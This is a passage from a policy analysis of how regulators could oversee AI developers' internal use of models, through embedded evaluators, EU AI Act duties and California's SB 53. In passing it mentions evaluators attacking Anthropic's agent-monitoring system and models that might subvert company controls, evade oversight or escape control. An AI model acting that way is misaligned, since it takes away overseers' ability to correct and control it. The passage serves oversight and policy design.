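On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on *embedded evaluations*. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines these as assessments in which qualified evaluators from outside the company get "employee-like access" to its internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The call asks whether the evaluators should see internal-only models and logs of internal deployment, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a company could redact or delay their reports, but it does not announce any new duty.

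Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on the developer as on the model. For example, an evaluator who can only send prompts to Model B cannot find out whether the developer monitors it everywhere staff run it.

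*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a few trials. In March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

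A longer trial is now under way. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of the agreements places six people inside the company for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models try to subvert the company's controls during internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

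Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators have a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board, and particularly serious ones to a government body if the company's own procedures failed. Raising concerns with the company first would let it fix most problems quickly, but the AI Office might not learn of a problem until it appeared in a quarterly report.

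Signatories to the Code already have to use independent external evaluators. The Commission could revise the Code to require signatories to give those evaluators access to internal systems and send the findings to the AI Office. The Commission can also appoint its own experts and demand employee-level access for them, although nobody has tested whether it could keep them in a company permanently.

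Hosting evaluators is probably the most expensive option short of a permanent inspectorate. Apollo's six-person team will spend 24 person-months on one group of questions at one company. Placing a team of that size at each of six developers would take 36 people, as many as the AI Office's whole evaluation unit had in August. Evaluators could also miss models outside the agreed scope, and a company that refused to host them would reveal nothing.

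### Amending the Act

Legislators could require any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to report regularly on every model it uses internally that is above the threshold. This would go further than adding "putting into service" to the rules on models. The duty would follow from the company's business in the EU, so it would cover even a model used only in California.

A new duty could take years because the Parliament and the Council would have to agree on the text. They left the notification duty unchanged when they amended the Act in the summer of 2026. Companies would need staff to prepare the reports, and the AI Office would need staff to read them. The law would still not cover a company with no product in the EU. It would also not cover an internal model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission designated the model.

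### California's SB 53

California has already passed a law, *SB 53* (2025), that explicitly addresses internal use. It applies to developers once they start training a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train, even if they never release it. The duties on internal use apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

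A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of these models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

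The developer then has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and they cannot be obtained through a public-records request. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

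The summary does not have to list internal models, their training compute or the tasks they perform. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what companies should disclose about internal use. They also name New York's RAISE Act among the laws that require non-public reports on such use.

| | Article 52 of the AI Act | SB 53's internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|
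| Trigger | A model passes 10^25 FLOP, or the provider knows that it will | A large developer assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of models above 10^26 operations |
| Timing | Once, within two weeks, often before training | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Content | Compute estimate and method | Summary of the risk assessment |
| Unreleased models | Disputed if the company never plans a release | Covered |
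| Publicity | The Commission must publish a list of models, but none appears to be public | Confidential |

At 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, Model B is below SB 53's compute threshold, even if every employee uses it. Its developer would not have to send California a summary about it, but would have to notify the Commission if it planned to release the model in the EU. Both laws could also fail to cover a well-funded research company that keeps its only model in-house, because the company might have no product in the EU and too little revenue to count as a large developer under SB 53.

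SB 53 took effect in 2026, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). No public record appears to show how many summaries the state received in the first year, which companies sent them or what they contained. That may not change soon, because the law does not require the Office of Emergency Services to publish anything about the summaries. The office does have to publish anonymised information about critical safety incidents every year from January 2027.

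California seems to want more information. In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues called SB 53 a critical first step but said that the state needed to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. A week later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, transparency about the use of AI to automate AI research, and a power to limit models that design their own successors. None of these proposals is law yet.

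### Objections and replies

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. If a competitor learned that Model B existed and how much compute its developer used for internal research, it could guess at the company's strategy and speed up its own work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose that companies give the details only to regulators and trusted third parties, and publish summaries, some after a delay.

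That protects companies from competitors who would read public disclosures, but it also creates a target for hackers, because an archive describing every leading developer's safeguards would be valuable to anyone trying to steal a model. California's need-to-know rule reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they can examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises and leave it there.

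The **burden on research** depends on how often companies must report. Testing a model's ability to do AI research can take a lot of compute and careful preparation, and a developer may give its staff a new version every few weeks. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They note that developers already run such tests for releases. This schedule seems manageable for a large company, as long as "major" does not come to include every new version.

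Supporters can defend EU supervision of research done abroad on the grounds that the risks cross borders, as the Hugging Face breach did, and that a company selling in the EU already accepts EU rules, though some will object that such research is none of the EU's business. California is in a better position to supervise this research, since, by its own count, 32 of the 50 leading private AI companies are based there. But the AI Office cannot count on California to pass on what it learns. SB 53 expressly allows officials to share incident and whistleblower reports with other US authorities, but has no such provision for internal-use summaries and does not mention foreign regulators. The simplest solution would be for companies to send the AI Office the same summary they send California, which would take almost no extra work.

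The AI Office's capacity is a harder problem. If the 30 or so companies that received information requests in August each reported every quarter, officials would get about 120 reports a year. Limiting the duty to the six most advanced developers would reduce this to 24, which a small team could read properly. The Office could also rely on embedded evaluators, but it would still need staff to judge and act on their findings.

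Reports may also become routine, with companies sending nearly the same text every quarter and officials filing it unread. Outside evaluators do not automatically prevent this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. It proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and publish the results. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that evaluators should keep full editorial control and be free to say where they disagree with each other or with the company.

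Precise claims make even a routine report useful later. Suppose Model B's developer reports every quarter that an expert reviews every change the model makes to training code, and an incident then shows that nobody was reviewing them. Officials would have a specific false statement to investigate, even if they had paid little attention to the report when it arrived.
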